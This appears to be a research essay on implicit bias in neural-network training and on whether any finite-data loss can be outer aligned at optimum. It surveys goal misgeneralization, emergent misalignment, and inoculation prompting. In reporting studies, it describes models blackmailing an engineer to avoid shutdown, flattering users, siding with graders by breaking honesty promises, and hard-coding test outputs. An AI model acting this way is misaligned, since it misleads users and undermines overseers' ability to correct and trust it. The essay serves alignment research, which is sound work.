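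*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys what mathematicians have proved about which solution training picks. The central result, from Soudry and colleagues, is that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the maximum-margin direction. This holds from any starting weights, provided some direction labels all the training data correctly and the step size is small enough.

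Once the weights are large, the examples closest to the boundary account for nearly all of the loss. An example with a score of 5 on the correct side contributes about 0.0067, and one with a score of 10 contributes about 150 times less. Lowering the loss therefore mostly means moving the boundary away from the nearest examples.

Training converges to the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. The gap shrinks roughly like 1/log T after T steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves it. Real training stops long before the limit. Vardi cites an analysis of a simple type of linear network in which the starting weights matter a great deal if training stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰, although they don't matter in the limit.

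### What is known about deep networks

The theorems are weaker for deep nonlinear networks, and the strongest ones cover only homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive factor α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. The network with one hidden unit is homogeneous because doubling both w and a quadruples its output.

Two groups of researchers studied these networks under gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that if the loss ever gets low enough, it goes on to approach zero, and the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. A KKT point satisfies certain conditions that every maximum-margin solution must satisfy.

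A KKT point satisfies those conditions but may not have the largest margin, even among nearby solutions. In the same way, the slope of a curve is zero at its lowest point but also at the top of a hill. Different starting weights may lead to different KKT points. The margin in this theorem is relative to the size of the weights, so it isn't the distance from an input to the boundary.

*The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020) extends the KKT result to Adam and RMSProp but shows that it fails for AdaGrad. On squared error, all three adaptive optimizers behaved alike and differed from gradient descent, so an optimizer's bias under one loss doesn't reliably predict its bias under another. For heavily overparameterized networks, *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?* (2020) gives an explicit example in which AdaGrad and gradient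 descent reach different zero-loss solutions.

Residual networks are generally not homogeneous, so the theorem for homogeneous networks doesn't cover them. The same is true of the transformers behind today's language models, which also use residual connections. In 2022, Vardi described the implicit bias of residual networks as not well understood.

The step size also restricts the choice. Chemnitz and colleagues show that gradient descent with step size η can settle only at zero-loss solutions where the loss has a curvature of at most 2/η. Near a solution with higher curvature, each step overshoots by more than the last. For example, the loss ½(1 − ab)² is zero wherever ab = 1, and its curvature there is a² + b². With a step size of 0.5, the limit is 4, so gradient descent can settle at a = b = 1, where the curvature is 2, but not at a = 2.5 and b = 0.4, where it is 6.41. With a step size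 of 0.1, the limit is 20, and gradient descent can settle at either.

Researchers often suggest that this preference for flat solutions explains why networks do well on new data, but the evidence is mostly heuristic and experimental. If the model in this example predicts abx, the steep and flat solutions compute the same function and do equally well on new data, so flatness can't be the full explanation.

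### Equal losses in language models

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that language models with the same pre-training loss can perform differently on downstream tasks. The researchers trained networks to fill in missing words in sentences generated from an artificial grammar. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196.

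They trained one transformer with 235 million weights normally, using AdamW, and another with an extra objective meant to make the network less useful for other tasks without changing how well it filled in words. They then compared how well a simple classifier could identify grammatical symbols from each network's internal activations.

| Model | Loss on missing words | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
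|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical network whose internal activations are just the correct probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss but performs worst on both tasks.

Any two networks that reach the lowest possible loss on this task give the same probabilities for the missing words, so on this task they differ only in their internals. Hubinger's January definition would therefore count them as one model. But developers usually train a pretrained network further, and that training starts from its weights and activations, so two networks that behave identically now may behave differently after the same fine-tuning.

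The gaps were smaller when nobody was trying to sabotage the network. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer with 330 million weights on a collection of novels, with and without two standard techniques for preventing overfitting. Both versions reached a loss of 1.85. After fine-tuning, the version trained with the techniques scored 84.4% on a question-answering benchmark, and the other scored 83.0%.

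*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to exploit this effect. A language model's training loss is an average over many sources, such as code, mathematics and ordinary prose. Two solutions can have the same average loss but differ in how far they are from the weights that would be best for each source. Suppose a model has one weight, which training has set to 0, and its loss on each source is a minimum value plus half the squared distance from that source's best weight. In the first case, the best weights for two sources are −1 and +1, and the minimum loss on each is 0. In the second case, the best weights are −0.2 and +0.2, and the minimum loss on each is 0.48. The average loss at 0 is 0.5 in both cases.

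Suppose a new task has its best weight twice as far out, at 2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The new task's loss at weight 0 is then 2 in the first case and 0.56 in the second. The second solution does much better on the new task, but this can't be predicted from the training loss.

The Nexus algorithm searches for solutions of the second kind. It takes a series of small trial steps, each on a randomly chosen source, and passes the total movement to an ordinary optimizer as if it were the gradient. This favours weights at which the gradients from different sources point in similar directions. In a comparison of models with 3 billion weights, Chen and colleagues report nearly the same pretraining loss as the baseline but accuracy gains of up to 15% on grade-school mathematics problems, 8% on harder mathematics problems and 4% on a coding benchmark. These gains are much larger than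 the 1.4-point effect on the question-answering benchmark in 2023, though the algorithm was designed to produce them.

### Different optimizers, different functions

Most research on optimizers has been about speed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should also choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce. The optimizer helps determine which functions training can reach, out of all those the network's architecture can express.

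Pascanu and colleagues' main example compares three optimizers on a small network that learned three tasks in a row, each using images of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently. In each trial, all three optimizers started from the same weights. The network trained with Shampoo, which accounts for how weights affect one another, forgot less of the earlier tasks than the networks trained with AdamW or stochastic gradient descent, and its internal activations varied in fewer directions. In a second test, a network learned the digits two at a time. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. They compare these small demonstrations to thought experiments.

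Something similar happens in language models. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* finds that pretraining with Muon and with AdamW leads to different trade-offs between learning a new task and forgetting old ones. But Muon often reaches a lower loss with the same compute, so comparisons have to separate the effect of a lower loss from the effect of a different solution.

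In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) directly measured the disagreement between functions. They trained networks to forecast how much the prices of large American stocks would fluctuate the next day, using four architectures and three optimizers (stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Muon). They trained each of the 12 combinations 13 times and tested the networks on 564,795 held-out observations. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 had no statistically significant difference in error.

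Two forecasts can have the same error and still disagree, as forecasts of 9 and 11 do when the true value is 10. To test whether the optimizer caused such disagreements, Cortesi and colleagues retrained the networks so that each optimizer started from the same weights and used the same data in the same order. They made three comparisons between optimizers for each architecture. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, forecasts from different optimizers differed by 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as forecasts from repeated runs of a single optimizer. The exception was Adam and Muon on transformers.

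The forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the size of a typical error, although the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7%. Portfolios built from these forecasts earned similar returns for the risk they took, but the amount they traded differed by up to 58%.

This is good evidence that different optimizers can produce different functions with nearly the same error, but the networks weren't exactly optimal. Stock prices are noisy, and a simple linear formula did slightly better than any of the networks. The researchers also tuned the step size and one other setting separately for each optimizer, so the comparison is between whole training set-ups, not just update rules.

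Less direct evidence comes from comparing stochastic gradient descent with a quasi-Newton method, which uses an estimate of how the loss curves to choose the direction of each step. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks on handwritten digits from 75 random starts with each method, and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. They looked for low-loss paths between pairs of solutions. The quasi-Newton solutions were more spread out than the gradient descent solutions, and in three of the four networks higher loss barriers separated them.

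But the quasi-Newton method also reached a considerably lower training loss, so the two methods didn't find different solutions at the same loss. The two methods had comparable losses on new images when the researchers stopped training early. Yu and Morozov measured distances between weights rather than between predictions, so some solutions that are far apart may compute nearly the same function.

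None of these experiments tested whether any of the solutions was aligned. They measured accuracy, forgetting and forecasts, and models can differ in those without having different goals.

### When no weights reach zero loss

The theorems about zero-loss solutions are hard to apply to large language models, because the lowest possible loss on natural text is well above zero. Suppose the opening "She put the keys on the" continues with "table" in one document and "shelf" in another. No model can give both words a probability of 1, so the best it can do is give each a probability of one half, for an average loss of about 0.69. Liu and colleagues note that models trained on real text typically don't reach even the lowest possible loss, because their size and training time are limited.

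Developers also often train language models on roughly one pass through the data, so nearly every passage is new to the model and the training loss is close to the expected loss on fresh text from the same source. In smaller networks that fit their training set perfectly, implicit bias helps explain why some solutions do better than others on new examples of the same kind. Liu and colleagues point out that the gap between training loss and loss on new text is typically small for language models, and that implicit bias instead affects how well they transfer to other tasks.

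For such models, the relevant solutions are usually the near-optimal ones, whose loss is close to the minimum. There can be many of these even when there is only one optimum. If we add a second example to the two-weight problem, with x = (0.01, 0) and y = 0.01, then w₁ must be 1 to fit it exactly, so (1, 2) becomes the only solution with zero loss. But the weights (3.4, 0.8) are off by only 0.024 on the new example, and their total loss is less than 0.0003.

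Gradient descent from (3, 0) with a step size of 0.1 still gets close to (3.4, 0.8) within a few steps, and the loss falls from 2 to almost zero. It then moves towards (1, 2) so slowly that covering half the remaining distance takes about 87,000 steps. Anyone watching the loss would probably have stopped training long before then. The resulting model would predict about 3.4 on the input (1, 0), while the only optimal model predicts 1.

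## Can solutions that score equally well in training differ in whether they are aligned?

The 2021 CoinRun experiments are the classic evidence that solutions with equal training scores can differ in whether they are aligned. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents consistently learned to go right across training runs with different random seeds.

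The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent kept going. The training method also uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate future reward. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two networks had learned different proxies for the coin from the same reward and the same levels.

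### Levels that separate the goals

Agents went for the coin far more often when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent also fetched coins from the rest of the level. The reward function stayed the same in both cases, but an agent that ignored the coin could now miss it in training.

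The second result also gives evidence about which solutions training favors. A policy that looks for coins only in the last fifth of a level would have earned full reward in training, yet training found one that looks everywhere. Langosco and colleagues saw a less helpful bias in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and tried regions of increasing size, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

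In another version of the maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. At test time the mouse had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted yellow things or lines. The reward and the training mazes would be the same either way, so they can't determine whether the agent is aligned.

These experiments were designed so that two goals earn the same reward in training, but they don't compare the measured training losses of two agents. Langosco and colleagues did not train a coin-seeking agent and a right-going agent to the same score on the same levels. But the agents trained with some randomly placed coins show that the network can implement a coin-seeking policy, and such a policy should earn as much reward, or nearly as much, on the original levels. So the reward on those levels did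 not determine which goal the agent would learn, and the bias of the training method led it to go right. Adding levels with randomly placed coins removed the ambiguity.

*CoinRun* reports an attempt to recover the goal of getting the coin. The original rewards were also consistent with the goal of reaching the right-hand end, so telling the two apart required new information. A proprietary algorithm examined unrewarded images from 50 levels with moved coins and produced a candidate reward function for each goal, and a person chose between them with a single bit of feedback. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, about 13 percentage points more than the standard agent.

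*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares training methods that choose their levels differently. In two environments, every method scored highly on levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal require the same actions. But methods that prioritize levels where the agent falls furthest below the best possible score were generally less likely to produce agents that pursue the proxy. The methods trained on different mixtures of levels, so this is evidence about how training data affects the goal an agent learns, rather than about which solutions training favors among those with equal loss.

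### Narrow and broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Every training example was a coding request. A model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well can give the same answers to those requests as a model that misbehaves everywhere. A loss that scores only those answers would then score both models equally.

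Training seems to favour the broad solution. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misbehaviour confined to one task. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models generalize broadly by default, possibly because the broad solution is more "stable", an idea it credits to Turner and colleagues.

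If the two solutions have the same loss, this preference must come from inductive bias. Showing that one solution is easier to reach in training doesn't by itself establish such a bias, because it may be easier to reach partly because it lowers the loss faster. How researchers obtain the narrow model matters too. Tan and colleagues list Turner and colleagues' work among methods that use additional data to teach a model one trait without another. Additional data change the average loss, so a narrow model obtained that way is an equally good solution to the original problem only if it fits the original examples equally well.

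Misalignment can also be more or less broad. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They asked each model 822 questions that could plausibly have an evil answer. For each question, they measured how far the original model's internal activations on that question were from their average on the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less evil when this distance was larger, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

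The researchers calculated the −0.73 correlation at the layer of each network where it was strongest, though the pattern also appeared at many other layers. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with human scores (about 0.6). Still, the result is hard to explain if the model has simply become evil.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the data while keeping the content, for example by turning bad medical advice in a conversation into the output of a Python function. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower with the code format. The two versions contain different text, so their training losses aren't comparable. The experiment therefore shows the effect of changing the data, not which of two equally good solutions training produces.

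Mixing in good data can make the misbehaviour conditional instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned models the same questions with and without cues from the training data, such as an instruction to give the answer as a Python string.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers without cues | Misaligned answers with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
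| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the mixed datasets, the loss favours a model that behaves differently on the two kinds of examples. A model that was malicious in ordinary chat would do badly on the harmless examples, and a model that always wrote secure code would do badly on the insecure-code examples. But the data contain no requests for life advice in the form of a Python string, so the model's response to such a request depends on how it generalizes from the training examples. Each row of the table uses different data, so the experiment doesn't match losses between rows.

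### The same answers with different prompts

In the last row of the table, the answers are the same insecure code that causes broad misalignment in the original experiment. Only the requests differ, because users now say they need vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as a class. Two papers from October 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this observation into a technique.

Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every insecure-code example without changing the answers. When they removed the instruction after training, the model still wrote insecure code but showed almost no broad misalignment. The same instruction also worked on a dataset of cheating at tasks and, more surprisingly, on one that expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

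Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising. If the instruction raises an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, for example, its cross-entropy loss falls from 4.61 to 0.69 before any training. That leaves less loss for training to reduce by changing the model's general behaviour. In support of this, Tan and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions did not prevent broad misalignment.

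The added instruction changes the inputs, and therefore the quantity that training minimizes, even though the answers and the formula for the loss stay the same. A fair comparison would score the ordinary and inoculated models on the original examples, without the instruction. Tan and colleagues' inoculated model might do well there, since it still writes insecure code when asked for code. If it did as well as the ordinary model, it would be close to the narrow solution that the puzzle requires, but the experiment compared only the models' behaviour and not their losses.

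In other cases, inoculation almost certainly finds a solution with a higher loss on the original training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on programs that pass one visible test by hard-coding the expected output. To inoculate the model, they added a request for this kind of cheating to the training prompts. When tested without the request, the inoculated models wrote more correct programs and cheated less than models trained in the ordinary way. That is better for users but should score worse on the original examples, where the recorded answers are all cheats, so inoculation helped by steering the model away from the optimum of the original loss.

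Inoculated models may also retain the unwanted behaviour and show it under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that models inoculated against insecure code still gave misaligned answers when a system prompt only told them to be truthful. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did this.

In a more tightly controlled experiment, they fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1, varying only the random seed. The training data combined 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They set aside one copy in which the inoculation failed, then asked the other nine for their names under the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" Some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

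The loss function and the data were the same for all these copies, so random choices during training must account for the difference. But the researchers didn't select copies with equal final losses, so some may have fitted the data better than others. Even so, this is stronger evidence about the training process than any comparison that also changes the prompts. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that networks with equal training performance can generalize differently because they compute their answers in different ways. If so, measuring the losses more carefully would not be enough to predict which copies will misbehave.

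### A tie between honesty and flattery

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, also keep the answers and change the prompts. They trained a model on politically slanted articles, with a label in each prompt stating the article's slant. At test time they asked for an unbiased answer. The model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. Correct labels make the articles easier to predict, which lowers the best achievable loss, so the losses in this comparison aren't matched either.

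Their second experiment comes very close to a tie. A model checks a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. If the answer is right, the model earns at least 1 for agreeing and nothing for disagreeing. If the answer is wrong, the model earns 1 for disagreeing and s for agreeing, where s varies between 0.5 and 1.5 to simulate a more or less suggestible judge.

If all values of s in this range are equally likely, s averages 1. A model with no information about s then scores the same on average whether it corrects a wrong answer or endorses it. Every policy that accepts right answers is therefore optimal, including one that never flatters the user and one that always does.

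Before training, the model endorsed 47.4% of wrong answers. After training without any information about s, it endorsed an average of 47.9% over nine runs. We would expect this if training were biased towards staying near the starting point. But Harris and colleagues also gave the model a bonus for randomness in its outputs, which favours endorsing about half of the wrong answers, so the bonus may explain part of the result.

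Stating the judge's suggestibility, s, in the prompt breaks the tie. The best policy is now to correct the user when s is below 1 and agree when it is above 1, which earns an average of 1.125 for each wrong answer instead of 1. Harris and colleagues then tested the models with s set to zero, a value they had left out of training. The models endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers on average, but six of the nine runs had learned to follow the label strongly, while the other three remained sycophantic. The two groups probably didn't earn the same reward in training, because a policy that ignores the label now earns less.

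### Equal test scores, unequal audits

Developers often judge alignment by test scores rather than by training loss, but models with equal test scores can also differ in whether they are aligned. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses tests that tempt a model to misbehave in a fictional dilemma, such as one in which it can blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three such tests.

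The researchers first trained the model on similar dilemmas in which it resists the temptation. About 10,000 examples reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated answers that made the same choice but included more reasoning about ethics, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. With more of this data, some 85 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a word), the rate fell to about 1%. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

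Training on a very different dataset, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, did lead to improvements that extended beyond the original tests. Just 3 million tokens of this advice produced the same improvement on those tests, and the resulting model also did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles for the model, the misbehaviour rate on the tests rose to 19%.

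Two models can therefore score about the same on a test of alignment and behave differently elsewhere. Their training losses weren't matched, though, and matching them would mean little because each loss is an average over different text. The experiment shows that the choice of data matters, but not which solution a training algorithm would reach with the data held fixed.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a test of bias. They prepared four versions of a smaller model, training three of them on documents about Anthropic's principles. They then trained all four with reinforcement learning on the same kinds of tasks. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. All four had the same reward and tasks, so the difference came from the starting weights, as it can in the two-weight model. However, they compared the models' behaviour over the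 run and did not match them on final reward.

### Pleasing the grader

A language model in reinforcement learning gets its reward from a grader, usually an automated one. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to score well with the grader behaves like a model that tries to do what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of model a reward-seeker and presents a way to tell the two apart.

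They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy reads that graders prefer a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

rate of the style when graders prefer it − rate of the style when users prefer it

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. Changing only what the model believes about the grader would not be enough, because a model that wants to please users might conclude that users share the grader's taste and adopt the style for their sake. The researchers saw models reason this way in early experiments.

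They checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training.

In one test, the model has to break a promise of honesty to complete its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that graders reward completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. When the two preferences were swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, but its choices in conflicts between users, leadership and EU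 law changed little.

Højmark and colleagues balanced the number and length of the documents about each party, but they didn't match training losses. The comparison between early and late versions also doesn't hold reward constant, because the later version had more training. The two copies show how one solution to o3's original training problem would behave if it had different beliefs, so they aren't rival solutions to that problem. A direct test would need a second model that earned the same reward as the late version but sided with the developers.

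The loss may also be partly responsible. If the original grader sometimes rewarded behaviour the developers didn't want, then pleasing the grader scored higher than following the developers, and the two policies weren't tied. Such rewards clearly can push a model towards pleasing the grader. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained specifically to cheat for reward shifted by 86 points.

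If the grader is accurate, a reward-seeker that correctly predicts it earns exactly the same reward as an aligned model. Moving the coin in some levels lowers the reward of an agent that always goes right, but the reward-seeker still earns full reward on every new task. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that more varied training data may fail to remove it.

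## With finite training data, can any loss function be outer aligned at optimum?

Placing coins at random in the training mazes would rule out the policy "go right", but no finite set of mazes rules out every misaligned policy. This gives a short proof that, under Hubinger's January 2020 definition, hardly any loss function computed from finite data is outer aligned at optimum.

### The proof

Let S be the finite set of training inputs, and suppose the loss L depends only on a model's outputs on S. Suppose also that there is an input x* outside S and an action a* so harmful that no model trying to do what we want would take it on x*.

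1. Take any optimal model M, so that L(M) = l*.
2. Define a twin, M′, that takes the action a* on x* and agrees with M on every other input.
3. Since x* is not in S, M and M′ have the same outputs on S, so L(M′) = L(M) = l*.
4. M′ is therefore optimal but isn't trying to do what we want, so L is not outer aligned at optimum.

The argument works for any M, including a perfectly aligned one, whatever L rewards. The only exceptions are losses of this kind that no model minimizes, which satisfy the definition vacuously.

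Suppose the company corrects its oversight and trains the robot in 10,000 mazes with coins in random places. The policy "go to the coin" has a loss of 0, but so does a policy that goes to the coin in every maze except the customer's, where it ignores the coin and rams a gas heater. The company could add the customer's maze to the training set, but another policy with a loss of 0 could misbehave in some other maze that isn't in the set. If a maze is a grid of 100 squares, each either wall or floor, there are about 10³⁰ possible layouts.

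Suppose the twin agrees with M on the 10,000 training mazes but acts as a hostile robot would in all the others. Its loss is still 0, and nobody would describe it as trying to fetch coins. This example avoids the objection that ramming a single heater could be an honest mistake, which the word "trying" permits.

The coin reward therefore fails even when coins are placed randomly, as it did when the coin was always on the right. A reward for ramming heaters also fails. Hubinger wanted a definition that would help him compare training schemes, and a definition that no loss function satisfies can't help with that. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* similarly rejects one reading of "optimal performance" because almost nothing would count as outer aligned under it.

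The definition covers every optimal model, including the twin, even though ordinary training algorithms would be very unlikely to produce a robot hostile to one customer. Other misaligned optima are less strange. "Go right" is simpler than "go to the coin", and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that, for many training distributions, inductive bias may lead to simplistic and dangerous solutions.

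### When the proof fails

The proof only works if some input is outside the training set. XOR has only four input pairs, so if the loss covers all four, there is no other input on which two models that match on the training set could differ. Few useful tasks are that small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, for example, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word prompts.

It also requires the twin to belong to the class of models under consideration. This is always true if the class contains all functions, but a small class may contain no twin. For instance, the linear model with two weights has only one zero-loss solution given two independent training examples that it can fit.

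A large network usually has a twin. Suppose we add x* to the network's d training examples, with a* as its "right" answer. Any weights that fit all d + 1 examples also fit the original d, and they produce a* on x*. Cooper's construction shows that such weights exist if the last hidden layer has at least d + 1 units. Practical networks are rarely that wide, but a narrower network also has a twin if it can fit the additional example along with the original d.

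Finally, a loss might depend on something other than outputs. For example, many developers add a small penalty for large weights. In the earlier problem with one training example, x = (1, 2) and y = 5, adding 0.005 × (w₁² + w₂²) to half the squared error leaves a single optimum, at about (0.998, 1.996). A loss like this could pass the test if its only optimum happened to be aligned. But among solutions that fit the data equally well, the penalty favours those with smaller weights, so it makes matters worse if "go right" takes smaller weights than "go to the coin".

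### One unchecked state

A twin that misbehaves in one maze out of 10³⁰ may never do any harm, because the robot may never meet that maze. The rarity of failures is less reassuring when the model can choose which situations to bring about. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many possible states, and humans give each one a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees only that the agent's values differ from the human ones on at most a fraction β of the states. The agent then steers the world towards whatever it values most.

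The agent's values are called catastrophic if human value falls to its worst possible level as the agent's power to steer grows without limit, whatever the starting point and the method of steering. If humans value some states more than others but consider none of them perfect, catastrophic values are possible exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. One wrong value can therefore be enough. An agent that assigns the value 1 to the worst state and agrees with humans about everything else will prefer the worst state to all others.

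The example in the paper is a railway junction where two trains meet two switches.

| Final state | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

Researchers who checked only the first three states would find perfect agreement between the agent's values and human values. Suppose all four states start out equally likely, and the agent multiplies the probability of each state by e^(k × the value it assigns that state) and then rescales, where k measures the agent's power. The average human value is 0.5 at k = 0, about 0.26 at k = 10, and 0.006 at k = 50. With 20 switches, the researchers would have to check every one of over a million states.

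Perfect states, which humans give the value 1, offer some protection against catastrophe. If there are m perfect states and humans use at least three different values overall, the agent must be wrong about at least m + 1 states for its values to be catastrophic, because it has to undervalue every perfect state and overvalue a terrible one. With 1,024 states, 100 of them perfect, the agent could be wrong about 100 states without its values being catastrophic in this sense, though the outcome could still fall short of what humans wanted.

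### Is one aligned optimum enough?

The obvious way to relax the definition is to require only that at least one optimal model be aligned. The coin reward meets this requirement, but so does a loss that equals 7 for every model, because every model is then optimal and some of them are aligned. The gradient of this loss is zero everywhere, so training with it would leave the robot with its random starting weights.

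The weaker test still rules out some losses. A reward for ramming heaters fails it, because an aligned robot wouldn't earn the highest possible reward. The test can detect a loss that penalizes good behaviour on the training inputs, but not one that fails to penalize bad behaviour.

One could instead require an aligned model to have strictly lower loss than every misaligned one. The constant loss fails this test, but so does every loss covered by the proof, because an aligned model always has a misaligned twin with the same loss.

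### What would "most" mean?

Perhaps the definition should require only that most optimal models be aligned. We could then ignore a few bizarre models that match an aligned model on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. However, "most" has no clear meaning until we choose how to count models.

If we count every function equally, requiring most optimal functions to be aligned is as hopeless as requiring all of them to be. Suppose a robot can go left or right in each of ten mazes outside the training set, and only one choice is acceptable in each. Training doesn't constrain these choices, so each way of behaving in the training mazes can be combined with 1,024 ways of behaving in the other ten, only one of which is acceptable in every maze. At most 0.1% of the optimal functions are therefore aligned, whatever the loss rewards, and the share shrinks as the number of unseen mazes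 grows.

We could count settings of the weights instead, but the result depends on how we write the weights down. In the problem with one training example, the zero-loss solutions with no negative weights form a line segment from (0, 2.5) to (5, 0). If we call a model safe when it predicts less than 2.25 on the input (1, 0), which means that w₁ is less than 2.25, then 45% of the segment's length is safe. If we write each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², as in the fourth training procedure above, the same solutions lie on a quarter of an ellipse, and about 52% of its length is safe. The majority changes from unsafe to safe, although the models, the data and the loss are the same.

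A third possibility is to give simpler functions more weight, for example by halving a function's weight for each additional bit in the shortest program that computes it. If "go right" takes 5 bits and "go to the coin" takes 20, "go right" gets 32,768 times as much weight. But program length depends on the programming language, and "go to the coin" could get more weight in a language with a built-in command for finding coins. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a limit to how much the lengths can differ, but it can be large enough to change which of two policies has more weight.

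The loss does not determine any of these measures. Cross and colleagues' theorems also establish only when catastrophic values are possible, not how probable they are. Someone could use the probability that a given training algorithm reaches each solution, but then the verdict would depend on the algorithm as well as the loss.

### Ngo's memorization objection

Hubinger's second attempt at a definition, in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020), required optimal loss on every data point a model ever encounters, in both training and deployment. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, suggested that Hubinger must mean every data point the model *could* encounter. Otherwise memorization would be enough to achieve optimal loss, since a model only encounters a finite number of inputs.

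Hubinger disagreed, considering Ngo's version stronger than he needed and harder to define because it depends on what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. He required only that the model give the optimal answer to every input it actually receives.

Another reader replied that this didn't address the objection. A model that had memorized the answers to this finite set would still have perfect loss, but intuitively it wouldn't be intent aligned. If memorization never counts as intent aligned, no objective can satisfy the definition.

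Suppose a robot encounters a million mazes in total during training and deployment. One of the functions in Hubinger's class is a table with the right moves for exactly those mazes and hostile moves for all others. A table with the right moves for only the training mazes wouldn't be optimal, because Hubinger included deployment. No developer could write the longer table without knowing the future, but it exists as a function, and the definition covers all optimal functions. In effect, S now includes every maze the robot ever encounters, and the proof still works with any maze it never encounters.

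If alignment only means never doing anything we would judge bad, the memorizing robot is aligned, because it fetches every coin that anyone ever asks it to fetch and never rams a heater. Its hostile moves don't matter under that definition because it never makes them.

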